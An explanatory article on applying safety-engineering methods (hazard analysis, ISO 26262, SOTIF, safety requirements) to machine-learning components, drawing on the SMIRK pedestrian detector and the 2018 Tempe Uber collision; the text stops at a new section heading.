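# Safety engineering for machine-learning components: why hazard analysis and model development do not fit together easily

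## How safety engineers analyse hazards and how learned components are built

Safety engineers identify how a machine could injure people or damage property, and reduce that risk to a level society accepts. Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software in which a training program adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. More and more products involve both. For example, a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians typically recognises them with a model trained on labelled pictures, so whoever is responsible for the car's safety is also responsible for that model.

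*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) lists as its first finding that the ML and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them before ML can deliver its expected benefits in physical systems. Its expert committee saw little contact between the two groups. According to the report, ML researchers do not generally model whole systems, write formal specifications or analyse failure modes. Safety standards call for components that engineers can interpret and trace, which ML researchers are still working out how to build. These conclusions rest on the committee's judgement rather than measurement, and they treat two large professions as if each were uniform, but the daily work on each side does look very different.

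### What a safety engineer does

A safety engineer's job is to identify hazards and show that a system's risk is acceptable. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. Such a robot might hit nobody on most days, but the hazard is still present. Risk combines how severe a harm is with how likely it is. The engineer compares that risk with a tolerable level, which depends on the setting. For example, people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. Safety engineers call a system safe if its risk is below the tolerable level, though others use the word differently.

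The National Academies set out the usual steps of a functional safety assessment, which deals with the harm a system could do if its parts fail or malfunction. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong and what could cause it. In the risk assessment, they estimate the likelihood and consequences of each hazard to decide where to focus their effort. They then develop a mitigation for every risk and turn the mitigations into written safety requirements for the system, its hardware and its software, along with requirements for testing each measure. They design and build the system only after completing these steps.

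Engineers then verify and validate the system. In safety engineering, verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its purpose. Both are needed because the specification itself can be wrong. Once the product is in use, engineers monitor it for anomalies and wear. They document the whole process, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

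Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole product, through its architecture, to the specification of single units. Implementation sits at the bottom. The right arm runs up through unit tests, integration tests and tests of the whole product, and at each level testers check the result against the document at the same height on the left. Engineers use the V-model to catch mistakes early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the product exists. The method works only if there is a document on the left for testers to check against.

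Three standards come up often. IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, which might suit a traffic light, to SIL 4, for something like an airliner's electronic flight controls. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. DO-178C covers aircraft software and sets objectives for the development process, with more objectives for software whose failure would have worse consequences.

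Hazard analysis produces more paperwork than outsiders expect. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the concept phase of ISO 26262, which comes before detailed design, to an ordinary car brake with antilock and stability functions and no learned components. They found nine vehicle-level hazards, wrote eight top-level safety goals and derived 198 functional safety requirements.

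### Rating one hazard: automatic emergency braking

Under ISO 26262 a team gives each hazardous situation three ratings:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that a typical driver could hardly prevent the harm.

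A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the development must be. ASIL D is the strictest and ASIL A the least strict. Below A is QM, for "quality management", where ordinary quality control is enough. Leaving out the zero classes, adding the three digits gives the same result as the table: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

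In *A simulation-based methodology for aiding advanced driver assistance systems hazard analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) used a driving simulator to rate the hazard of an emergency braking system failing to brake as the car closes on an obstacle. They switched the function off and ran twelve standard test scenarios against another car, with a simulated driver who never brakes. They rated severity by the relative speed at impact, with 36 km/h or more counting as S3, and controllability by the time to collision, with four seconds or more counting as C1 and under three seconds as C3. The simulation could not determine exposure, so they used E4 throughout, reasoning that these traffic situations are common.

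In one run, the car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h. The relative speed at impact is 42 km/h and the time to collision is 8.9 seconds. The run is therefore rated S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. In another run, the car is 12 metres behind a vehicle that brakes hard. The relative speed at impact is almost the same, 41 km/h, but the time to collision is one second. The shorter time changes C1 to C3, which raises the total to 10 and gives ASIL D.

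Seven of the twelve scenarios received ASIL B, and only the 12-metre case received D. Sini and Violante treated that case as foreseeable misuse because the driver had deliberately closed the gap. They assigned ASIL B to the safety goal that the system brakes when there are obstacles in front of the vehicle. The arithmetic is mechanical, but analysts must choose which situations to count, so another team could defend D from the same runs.

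They also left out the opposite hazard, braking for no reason. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, considered both hazards for SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that exists only in a simulator. They rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking" as high in severity, possibly fatal, and very hard to control, since the driver has no chance to counteract it. They gave these ratings in words and assigned no ASIL. If the words are translated into classes, with exposure class E4 for both hazards, the missed pedestrian would be ASIL B and ghost braking C or D. Most people would guess the reverse. The result depends on having a driver as a backup and would change in a car without one.

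### Four ways to look for hazards

ISO 26262 lets engineers choose the analysis method. Some methods start from a fault in a component and trace its effects, while others start from a bad outcome and work back to its causes.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from possible failures to their effects. Its name goes back to a US military standard of 1949. The analyst takes each part or step in turn and asks how it can fail and what would happen if it did. For example, a wheel-speed sensor might get stuck at zero, and the analyst would trace the effects up to the behaviour of the car.

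Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event, such as "car hits pedestrian without braking", to its possible causes. The analyst puts the event at the top of the tree and breaks it down into conditions joined by AND or OR (the system gives no brake command AND the driver does not react), continuing until each branch reaches a basic event such as a broken wire.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the analyst starts with what each function should do and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "late" to identify how its behaviour could deviate from the design intent. For the function "apply the brakes when a collision is imminent", the analyst would identify braking too weakly ("less") and braking too late ("late").

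System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with a model of what controls what in a system, such as a car's driver, braking computer and brakes. The analyst then identifies the circumstances in which giving a command, omitting it or timing it badly would be unsafe, and looks for the causes. One possible cause is that a controller acts on wrong information about the road even though every part works as specified. This is one reason the method attracts people who study learned components.

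Becker and colleagues combined HAZOP and STPA to find the hazards of their brake, then used FMEA and STPA to trace the causes. Mixing methods is common because none guarantees a complete list. According to the chapter *Safety*, the methods structure people's thinking but cannot replace expertise or experience.

### How a pedestrian detector is made

An ML developer collects data for models, trains models, or tests them. A learned component consists of a model and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. SMIRK is a good example because Borg and colleagues published the whole process, including the data.

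The SMIRK team first defined the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They chose easy driving conditions: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. To generate the data, they ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios that varied walking speed, direction and position. They added 100 scenarios in which spheres, cones and other plain shapes cross the road. Each image needs a label, in this case a box around the pedestrian. The simulator tracks the position of every figure, so it could produce the boxes automatically. With real footage, people have to draw them, and a missing or misplaced box can damage the model.

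The team divided the data into three sets by figure, so that no figure appeared in more than one. They used the development data to build the model and the internal test data to check it. Engineers from another company, who had no part in developing the model, used the verification data for a final test. The catalogue's only child figure was in the verification set.

Training comes next. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong the model's output is on one image. For a model f with parameters θ, and n training images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

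L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The training program takes a few images at a time (eight, for SMIRK), adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this with the next few. For SMIRK's detector, which has about 7.5 million parameters, the program went through the training images ten times. The loss rarely reaches zero. Because L is an average, a kind of image that makes up a thousandth of the data has very little effect on the result. As the National Academies observe, learning methods tend to do well on common cases to the detriment of uncommon ones, although developers can give chosen cases more weight.

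After training, the developer tunes settings on held-out data, which the training program has not used. SMIRK's model gives each box it proposes a confidence score, and the developer must choose the threshold score at which a box counts as a pedestrian. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed pedestrians. Borg and colleagues used 27,843 held-out images to choose a threshold of 0.448, aiming to keep false alarms to about one per thousand images. ML developers call the held-out data "validation data", a term unrelated to what safety engineers mean by validation.

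The developer then measures the model's performance. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, but it can be misleading. If 20 images in 1,000 contain a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is 98% accurate. Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the model finds, so the same detector has a recall of zero. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are really pedestrians. On SMIRK's internal test data, the model found 134,948 of 135,139 pedestrians, a recall of 99.9%, and raised 711 false alarms, for a precision of 99.5%.

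These figures are excellent, but the model did much worse when the pedestrian's box touched the edge of the frame, as when someone is just entering the camera's view. Recall on those images was 78%. They made up 778 of the 139,526 test images, or 0.6%, but contained 169 of the model's 191 misses. The team found this problem, which can't be seen in the overall recall, because they had decided in advance to report such cases separately.

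Generalisation is a model's ability to do well on data it did not train on. *Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) describes the opposite failure, overfitting, as learning patterns that hardly occur beyond the training examples. SMIRK generalised well within its limited setting. On the final verification data, which contained figures new to the model, recall was 97.9%, and nearly all the misses were of the child. Most of the missed children stood more than 80 metres away and filled only a few pixels, so novelty alone does not explain the misses. The model found about 99% of the children within 80 metres.

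All such figures hold for data that resemble the test data. Distribution shift is the name for what happens when deployment data differ from training data, and the National Academies give three causes:

- The training data can have gaps, so that a model trained on stop signs in good conditions has trouble with signs in harsh weather.
- The data can come from a simulator that does not match the real world. This would affect SMIRK on any actual road, and its makers warn against ever installing it in a vehicle.
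- The mix of cases can change. A medical imaging model from a university hospital may do worse among rural patients or military veterans, because cases that were rare in training have become common.

The usual remedy for all three is to collect examples of what went wrong, add them to the data and train again.

### Where the two sequences fail to meet

| The safety engineer | The ML developer |
|---|---|
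| defines the system and its operating conditions | chooses a task and gathers examples of it |
| lists hazards and rates their risk | picks a loss function and a metric |
| writes requirements and passes them down to each component | labels the data |
| designs and builds to the requirements | trains a model to reduce average loss |
| verifies each level, then validates the whole | tunes on held-out data and measures on test data |
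| monitors the product and controls every change | collects new data and retrains |

The second row shows the widest gap. The ordinary ML workflow does not require anyone to ask who could get hurt. A loss function measures how wrong a bounding box is, and unless the developer adds weights, it penalises a miss five metres from the bumper the same as an equally bad miss on the horizon. SMIRK had a hazard list only because its team, which included people from automotive safety, held a hazard workshop before training the model.

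In the third row, the safety engineer expects a written specification for every component, but a learned component has none in the usual sense, because nobody can describe in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. The National Academies conclude that the training examples are the specification, and that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. The tester at the bottom of the V therefore has to check the model against more examples instead of a document.

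Safety engineers and model developers also count errors differently. Borg and colleagues scored a detection as false if the predicted box and the true box shared less than half of their combined area. Some of these "false positives" were badly drawn boxes around real pedestrians, and braking for them would have been right. A collision can also happen without a detection error. When the team tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, it detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian had started 20 metres ahead and run towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second.

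The last row shows that both sides keep working after release, but they handle changes differently. A safety engineer expects a change to be justified by an analysis of what it affects, whereas an ML developer normally fixes a fault by releasing a new version. Retraining can alter any of the model's millions of parameters, including those behind behaviour that had already passed its tests, so the old test results may not hold for the model now in the car.

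## What each discipline means by safety, risk and failure

Safety engineers and ML developers share many terms, and this hides some of their disagreements. People ask about a term they have never heard, such as "fault tree", but they don't ask what the other person means by a familiar one, such as "validated".

| Word | Usual meaning in safety engineering | Usual meaning in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
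| Safety | an acceptably low risk of harm from the whole system | often, a model that behaves reliably or as its developers intended |
| Risk | the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood | the average loss over all the data a model might meet |
| Validation | checking that the system is fit for its purpose | tuning or choosing a model with held-out data |
| Robustness | the system keeps working acceptably despite bad inputs, broken parts and harsh conditions | the model's answers stay right when its inputs change |
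| Error | a mistake or a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure | the gap between a model's answers and the right ones |

Usage varies within both professions, most of all for "safety".

### Risk, validation, robustness and error

Both meanings of "risk" produce a number, which makes them easy to confuse. In learning theory, the risk of a model f is its expected loss:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

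Here ℓ is the loss function, x is an input, y is the correct answer for x, and E is the average over every case the model might meet, weighted by how common each case is. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss ten people in a thousand, one at a distance of 60 metres and the other at 8 metres. Unless the developer has weighted the loss by distance, the detectors have the same risk in the ML sense. A safety engineer would consider the misses at 8 metres far more dangerous, because a car takes many more pictures of someone 60 metres away before reaching them. The right weights would have to come from a hazard analysis, and the severity of a miss also depends on things the picture doesn't show, such as whether a driver is watching the road.

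Confusion over "validation" can make weak evidence look strong. SMIRK's developers tuned the model's confidence threshold on their validation images, so results on those images will tend to look a little too good. A manager who reads that the model "passed validation" may think somebody has tested the finished brake and found it fit for use.

ML developers usually call a model robust if its answers stay correct when someone alters the input, for example by adding noise to a picture or sticking tape on a road sign. Safety engineers apply the word to the whole system. They can call a car robust even if mud on the lens easily causes its model to make errors, provided the car detects the blocked camera and slows down. A model that stays accurate under every kind of noise in its test set does not protect a car whose camera cable has come loose.

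"Error" gave so much trouble to Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, that they put a notice about it at the front. Their white paper comes from a working group of aerospace, rail and car engineers. Most of the time they use "fault" or "error" for whatever causes a system to stop performing its intended function. In learning theory, however, an error is a distance between two functions, and they list three such distances:

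- **Approximation error** is the distance between the true function and the closest one that the chosen type of model could represent.
- **Estimation error** arises because the training data are only a sample, so the best function for the sample differs from the best one overall.
- **Optimisation error** arises when the training program stops at parameters that are not the best ones for the data.

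Almost every trained model makes some errors. A developer who reports an error rate of 2% is describing normal performance, but a safety engineer may take "error" to mean a defect that someone should trace and remove.

### Safety and intent

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that AI developers have confused safety with a system doing what people want. Heidy Khlaaf wrote the paper at the security firm Trail of Bits, and it has been on the preprint server arXiv since June 2026. The argument runs as follows:

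1. AI researchers define value alignment as designing systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values throughout their operation.
2. Engineers already have a term for a statement of what a system must do to satisfy people's intent or needs. They call it a system requirement.
3. Intent and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is a type of system requirement.
4. Safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, including people, nature and property.
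5. A system can do harm while meeting its requirements, because the intent itself leads to harm. It can also do harm by failing in the attempt to meet them.

Evidence that a system does what people intended is therefore not evidence that it is safe. Khlaaf illustrates this with two requirements for a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts in front of a cyclist to reach its lane meets the system requirement but violates the safety requirement.

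The third step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who defines AI safety as alignment can reply that people's values include not getting hurt. The car that cut in front of the cyclist met the written requirement but did not do what people wanted. Alignment researchers would call that misalignment, and much of their work is about this gap between what developers specify and what they want. Others define AI safety as preventing accidents, meaning unintended harm. They can reply that their definition has always included harm, and that they leave deliberate misuse to other specialists.

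Khlaaf anticipates the reply about values, arguing that a large and complex system will have unexplored ways of failing however good the intent, so somebody still has to assess the risks. This is her stronger point because it holds whichever definition one prefers. If "aligned" includes "does no harm", then showing that a system is aligned requires first listing the ways it could do harm, which is a hazard analysis. Asking people which of two outputs they prefer would not reveal hazards such as a lane change that makes a cyclist swerve.

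Khlaaf responds to those who focus on preventing accidents that safety engineers assess hazards rather than accidents or failures, because it is often hard to connect a single failure to an accident. An engineer who waited for accidents or looked only for malfunctions would have nothing to report about the speeding delivery robot until it hit someone.

Khlaaf also worries that developers who borrow a term get credit for rigour they have not shown. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation detects and responds to it. AI developers use the phrase for probing a language model for harmful outputs, which she considers closer to stress testing. A customer who knows only the cybersecurity meaning could easily overestimate what the developer has done.

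### Safety and reliability

The other common substitute for safety is reliability. The International AI Safety Report, published by 96 experts in January 2025 and focused on general-purpose AI, defines the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and gives dangerous information, malicious use and costly malfunctions as examples. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter.

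*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) objected to both definitions within days. Roel Dobbe draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. In that tradition, the system includes the people who use and operate it, their instructions and the organisation around them, because harm often arises in the interaction between people and machines. A definition of the system that leaves out its users also leaves out remedies such as training them or changing their procedures.

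Dobbe mainly criticizes the report for treating safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. He argues that reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a facial recognition system can work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. SMIRK provides a physical example, since its two simulated collisions happened even though the detector had made no mistake.

Dobbe also argues that reliability is not necessary for safety. Airlines use AI models to predict the weather, and wrong predictions cost money but are usually acceptable, because crews receive new measurements during the flight and know how to handle a sudden change. But an unreliable component is tolerable only while something else catches its mistakes, which Dobbe partly concedes with the condition "as long as the broader sociotechnical system is designed properly". If a car has no driver and only one way of detecting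 pedestrians, the detector's reliability matters a great deal.

The charge is also a little too strong, since the International AI Safety Report's definition does mention malicious use, and its chapter on managing risk recommends system-safety methods. Dobbe acknowledges this but complains that the recommendation is missing from the executive summary. Still, the central point has wide support among safety engineers. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants considered a "safety metric" for an ML component a contradiction in terms, because only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. They preferred to give components performance metrics, each tied to a particular requirement.

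### Random failures, systematic failures and functional insufficiencies

Khlaaf, following an international vocabulary standard, defines a failure as the loss of a system's ability to perform a required function, or its inability to perform within specified limits. By this definition, a component cannot fail until somebody has written down what it should do, which is a problem when its intended behaviour is given only by examples. Safety engineers also define related terms differently. Khlaaf describes a fault as the manifestation of an error, as when a programmer's mistake leaves a defect in the code. Delseny and colleagues say the fault comes before the error and changes the state of the system.

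There is more agreement about how failures happen. Random failures occur in hardware, as when a wire corrodes or radiation disrupts a chip. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but manufacturers can measure how often parts of that type do. Installing a second wire helps, because two independent wires seldom break at the same time.

Systematic failures come from the design. ISO 26262 describes them as having a definite cause that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can eliminate. Khlaaf's example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same variable at the same time. The failure can recur whenever that timing does. Running a second copy of the program does not help, because it contains the same mistake. Engineers therefore traditionally assign no failure rate to software and instead require a stricter development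 process where a failure would do more harm. Khlaaf also rejects FMEA for learned components because she regards it as a technique for hardware that fails at random.

Both categories assume that something has gone wrong inside the product. But a car that fully complies with ISO 26262 can still cause accidents if its behavioural logic is wrong, as *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) observes. This kind of shortcoming is called a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function cannot do what the situation demands even though no part is broken.

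### SOTIF and triggering conditions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) addressed this gap in 2019 with a preliminary specification, which covered only systems that a driver must supervise constantly. The full standard that followed, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety. ISO 21448 adds another cause of harm for engineers to look for.

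An insufficiency can lie in a product's specification or in its performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of both. If the specification of a cruise control does not fully cover the distance to the vehicle in front, the car may follow too closely even though it meets the specification. A motorway driving function cannot process an unusual road sign that its specification omitted. Performance insufficiencies include a radar with too short a range, a computer that is too slow and a steering system with too little power.

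An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only under particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the steps for a component such as an object detector. A combination of conditions in the scene activates the insufficiency, the detector produces a wrong output, and this output contributes to hazardous behaviour by the vehicle. For a missed object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and whatever else made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. In SMIRK, the insufficiency was poor recall at the edge of the frame, which a person stepping into view from the side could activate.

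ISO 26262 follows the V-model. SOTIF (ISO 21448) instead sorts scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains. The aim is to shrink both unsafe groups. Engineers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the function or restricting where people may use it. They must first discover an unknown one, and no standard can define when they have discovered enough. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar complained that ISO 21448 still gives no guidance on how much remaining risk is acceptable, and one group called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing ML.

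The distinction is ambiguous partly because the same missed pedestrian can be classed as a functional insufficiency or a systematic failure, depending on what the specification says. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* lists misclassification by an object detector as a functional insufficiency. But if the specification requires the detector to find every pedestrian within 80 metres, a miss at 50 metres violates it, and an engineer could reasonably call that a systematic failure.

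### How a deterministic model can have an error probability

People in both disciplines describe learned components as random. Khlaaf calls the behaviour of ML models non-deterministic, and Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) takes the opposite view of a model that does not learn during use. Such a model is a fixed mathematical function, so its errors are systematic: the same input always produces the same output, whether right or wrong.

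These descriptions mostly concern different things. Training usually involves chance, for example in the order of the images, so two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Language models, which Khlaaf had largely in mind, often generate words partly at random. A pedestrian detector with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same picture. It can still appear random, because a camera hardly ever takes exactly the same picture twice and a tiny change in the picture may change the output.

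To get a probability from a deterministic model, Pai treats the inputs as random. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Pr_X(x) the probability that input x comes up. Let 1_f(x) equal 1 if the model f gives a wrong answer for x, and 0 if it gives the right answer y. Then the probability of an error is

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr_X(x), summed over all x in X.

In words, this is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. All the randomness comes from Pr_X, because whether the model is right or wrong on a given input is fixed.

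In SMIRK's tests, for example, the model missed about 1 pedestrian in 700 overall, but 22% of the few at the edge of the frame and fewer than 1 in 6,000 of the rest. If the same car operated in a place where 10% of pedestrians appeared at the edge of the frame, and the miss rates within the two groups stayed the same, the model's parameters would not change, but its overall probability of a miss would rise to about 1 in 46, roughly fifteen times as high.

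So an error probability depends on both the model and where people use it. A wire's failure rate also depends on conditions such as heat and vibration, but engineers know a good deal about how those conditions affect wires. For a model, they need a good estimate of Pr_X, and Pai considers a careful description of Pr_X a key part of defining the ODD. Successive errors are also not independent. Two pictures of the same person a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the person in one will often miss them in the other. A second copy of the model does not help, because it gives the same wrong answers.

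Pai notes that other authors call the same quantity the "true error" or the "probability of misclassification per random input". If the loss is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for any right one, it is also what an ML developer calls "risk". A safety engineer would call it a failure probability, because it leaves out severity. Turning it into a numerical safety target takes further work, because it counts every wrong answer as a failure, whether or not that answer could hurt anyone.

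### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a point without a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had detected. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was a little over 100 metres away.

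| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | The software predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object by turns | standing still and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
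| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path; collision imminent |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the design rules that made this dangerous. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also treated unknown objects as stationary, and it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road unless they were near a crosswalk.

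Under another rule, if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 63 km/h.

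The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving, partly to avoid interference between the two sets of radars. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In the simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

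The automated driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and the mechanical inspection found no defect that could have contributed, so a random failure does not appear to explain the crash. The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency, and the missing provision for people who cross away from crosswalks was an insufficiency of the specification. A woman pushing a bicycle across the road was the triggering condition for both. One could also call the causes systematic, because they would have recurred in the same circumstances and only a redesign could remove them. Uber's redesigned software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, it began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

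The case also shows how meanings of "safe" differ. An analyst who equated safety with reliability would have found no failed part, and one who equated it with doing what the designers intended would have found that the software withheld braking as planned. An analyst would have found the problem only by asking whether the vehicle could hurt somebody.

The NTSB names no hazard analysis method, so we can only infer which kind could have found the cause beforehand. A list of how each sensor or circuit might break would have missed it, because none of them broke. A SOTIF analysis would have included asking which road users could trigger hazardous behaviour, and people crossing away from a crosswalk were foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators had met jaywalkers on their drives, and their training included test-track exercises with dummies representing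 jaywalkers. The software's design did not reflect what people in the company already knew.

STPA seems the best fit for the braking delay. An analyst would have asked when withholding the brakes is unsafe and who is supposed to act instead. The operator was supposed to act, but received no alert when the delay began. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier.

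The discarded history would have been harder to find. An analyst would have had to ask how the software could mistake a moving person for a stationary object, and someone who knew the code would have had to answer. Uber's group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager at the time, so it is doubtful that anyone would have done such an analysis. It is also easy to be confident about any of these methods after reading the accident report.

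### The missing fault model

All of these methods depend on the analyst knowing roughly how things go wrong. Engineers call this knowledge, once organised, a fault model. A wire can break, touch another wire or make poor contact, so its fault model is short. The fault model for conventional software is longer and includes race conditions and wrong units. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, such models rest on validated theories of how hardware and software operate, which is why engineers know what to control during development and what to test afterwards.

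The seminar's participants concluded in 2024 that learned components have nothing comparable to the physical laws that govern hardware or the logical laws that govern ordinary software. Neither kind of law explains why a trained model gives a correct answer. "We as yet lack a theory of their operation", the report states, or at least one good enough to support convincing verification and validation. This statement summarises a group discussion, and the report deliberately attributes no views to individuals, so readers cannot tell how many participants held it or how firmly. A summary of another session at the seminar, however, argued that because safety belongs to the whole system, using ML for single components should not radically change safety engineering.

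Learning theory identifies where error enters a model and, under suitable assumptions, can put an upper limit on how much error to expect. *STEAM & MoSAFE* describes how a wrong output from a detector can turn into dangerous driving. But engineers still cannot know in advance which inputs a given model will get wrong. SMIRK's developers had no theory that would have led them to check the edge of the frame rather than somewhere else. The seminar report advises engineers to use learned components only for functions whose failure they can accept until such a theory exists, and to treat those uses as a chance to learn how the components fail.

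## Writing safety requirements for behaviour learned from data

Engineers can try to specify what a model must do correctly even when they cannot predict which inputs it will get wrong. In conventional practice, they do this with safety requirements.

### What a safety requirement must do

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, describe the chain of requirements under ISO 26262. Developers write a safety goal for each hazardous event and give the goal an ASIL. Functional safety requirements state what the system must do to achieve the goal. Technical safety requirements state how hardware and software will do it, and the chain ends with requirements for each piece of hardware and software.

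A requirement has to state a behaviour clearly enough that two engineers who read it would build the same thing. An engineer must be able to trace it to the hazard that made it necessary, and a tester must be able to check whether the product meets it. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) adds that when someone records that one requirement came from another, they must also explain why meeting the lower-level requirements is sufficient to meet the higher-level one.

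Antilock brakes suit this method well. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the physical models behind them are complete enough for engineers to derive a full technical specification. An engineer can state, for example, how much a wheel may slip before the controller reduces the brake pressure, and a tester can measure the slip.

The requirement "detect every pedestrian" is easy to trace to a hazard, a car that fails to brake for someone, but it is useless as a test criterion because any real detector would fail it. SMIRK's detector would fail even though it found 99.9% of the pedestrians in its internal tests. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, lists what a usable version would have to state: what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian must be before the model is allowed to miss them, and how many times in a row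 the model can miss a pedestrian before the car does something unsafe.

Burton expresses such a requirement as a contract:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for every input i

Whenever an input i satisfies the assumptions A, the model's output M(i) must satisfy the guarantee G. The assumptions might be daylight and a clean lens, and the guarantee might be a box around every person within 50 metres who is at least half visible. Guarantees can also cover how stable the outputs are under small input changes, such as sensor noise, and whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right. Nobody can prove the contract for every possible picture, so engineers infer from tests that it holds, usually against a numerical target.

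The contract is more precise than "detect every pedestrian", but it still depends on knowing what counts as a pedestrian. To check the guarantee on a picture, a tester needs to know which pedestrians are in it, and that information comes from whoever labelled the picture.

### The training data as a specification

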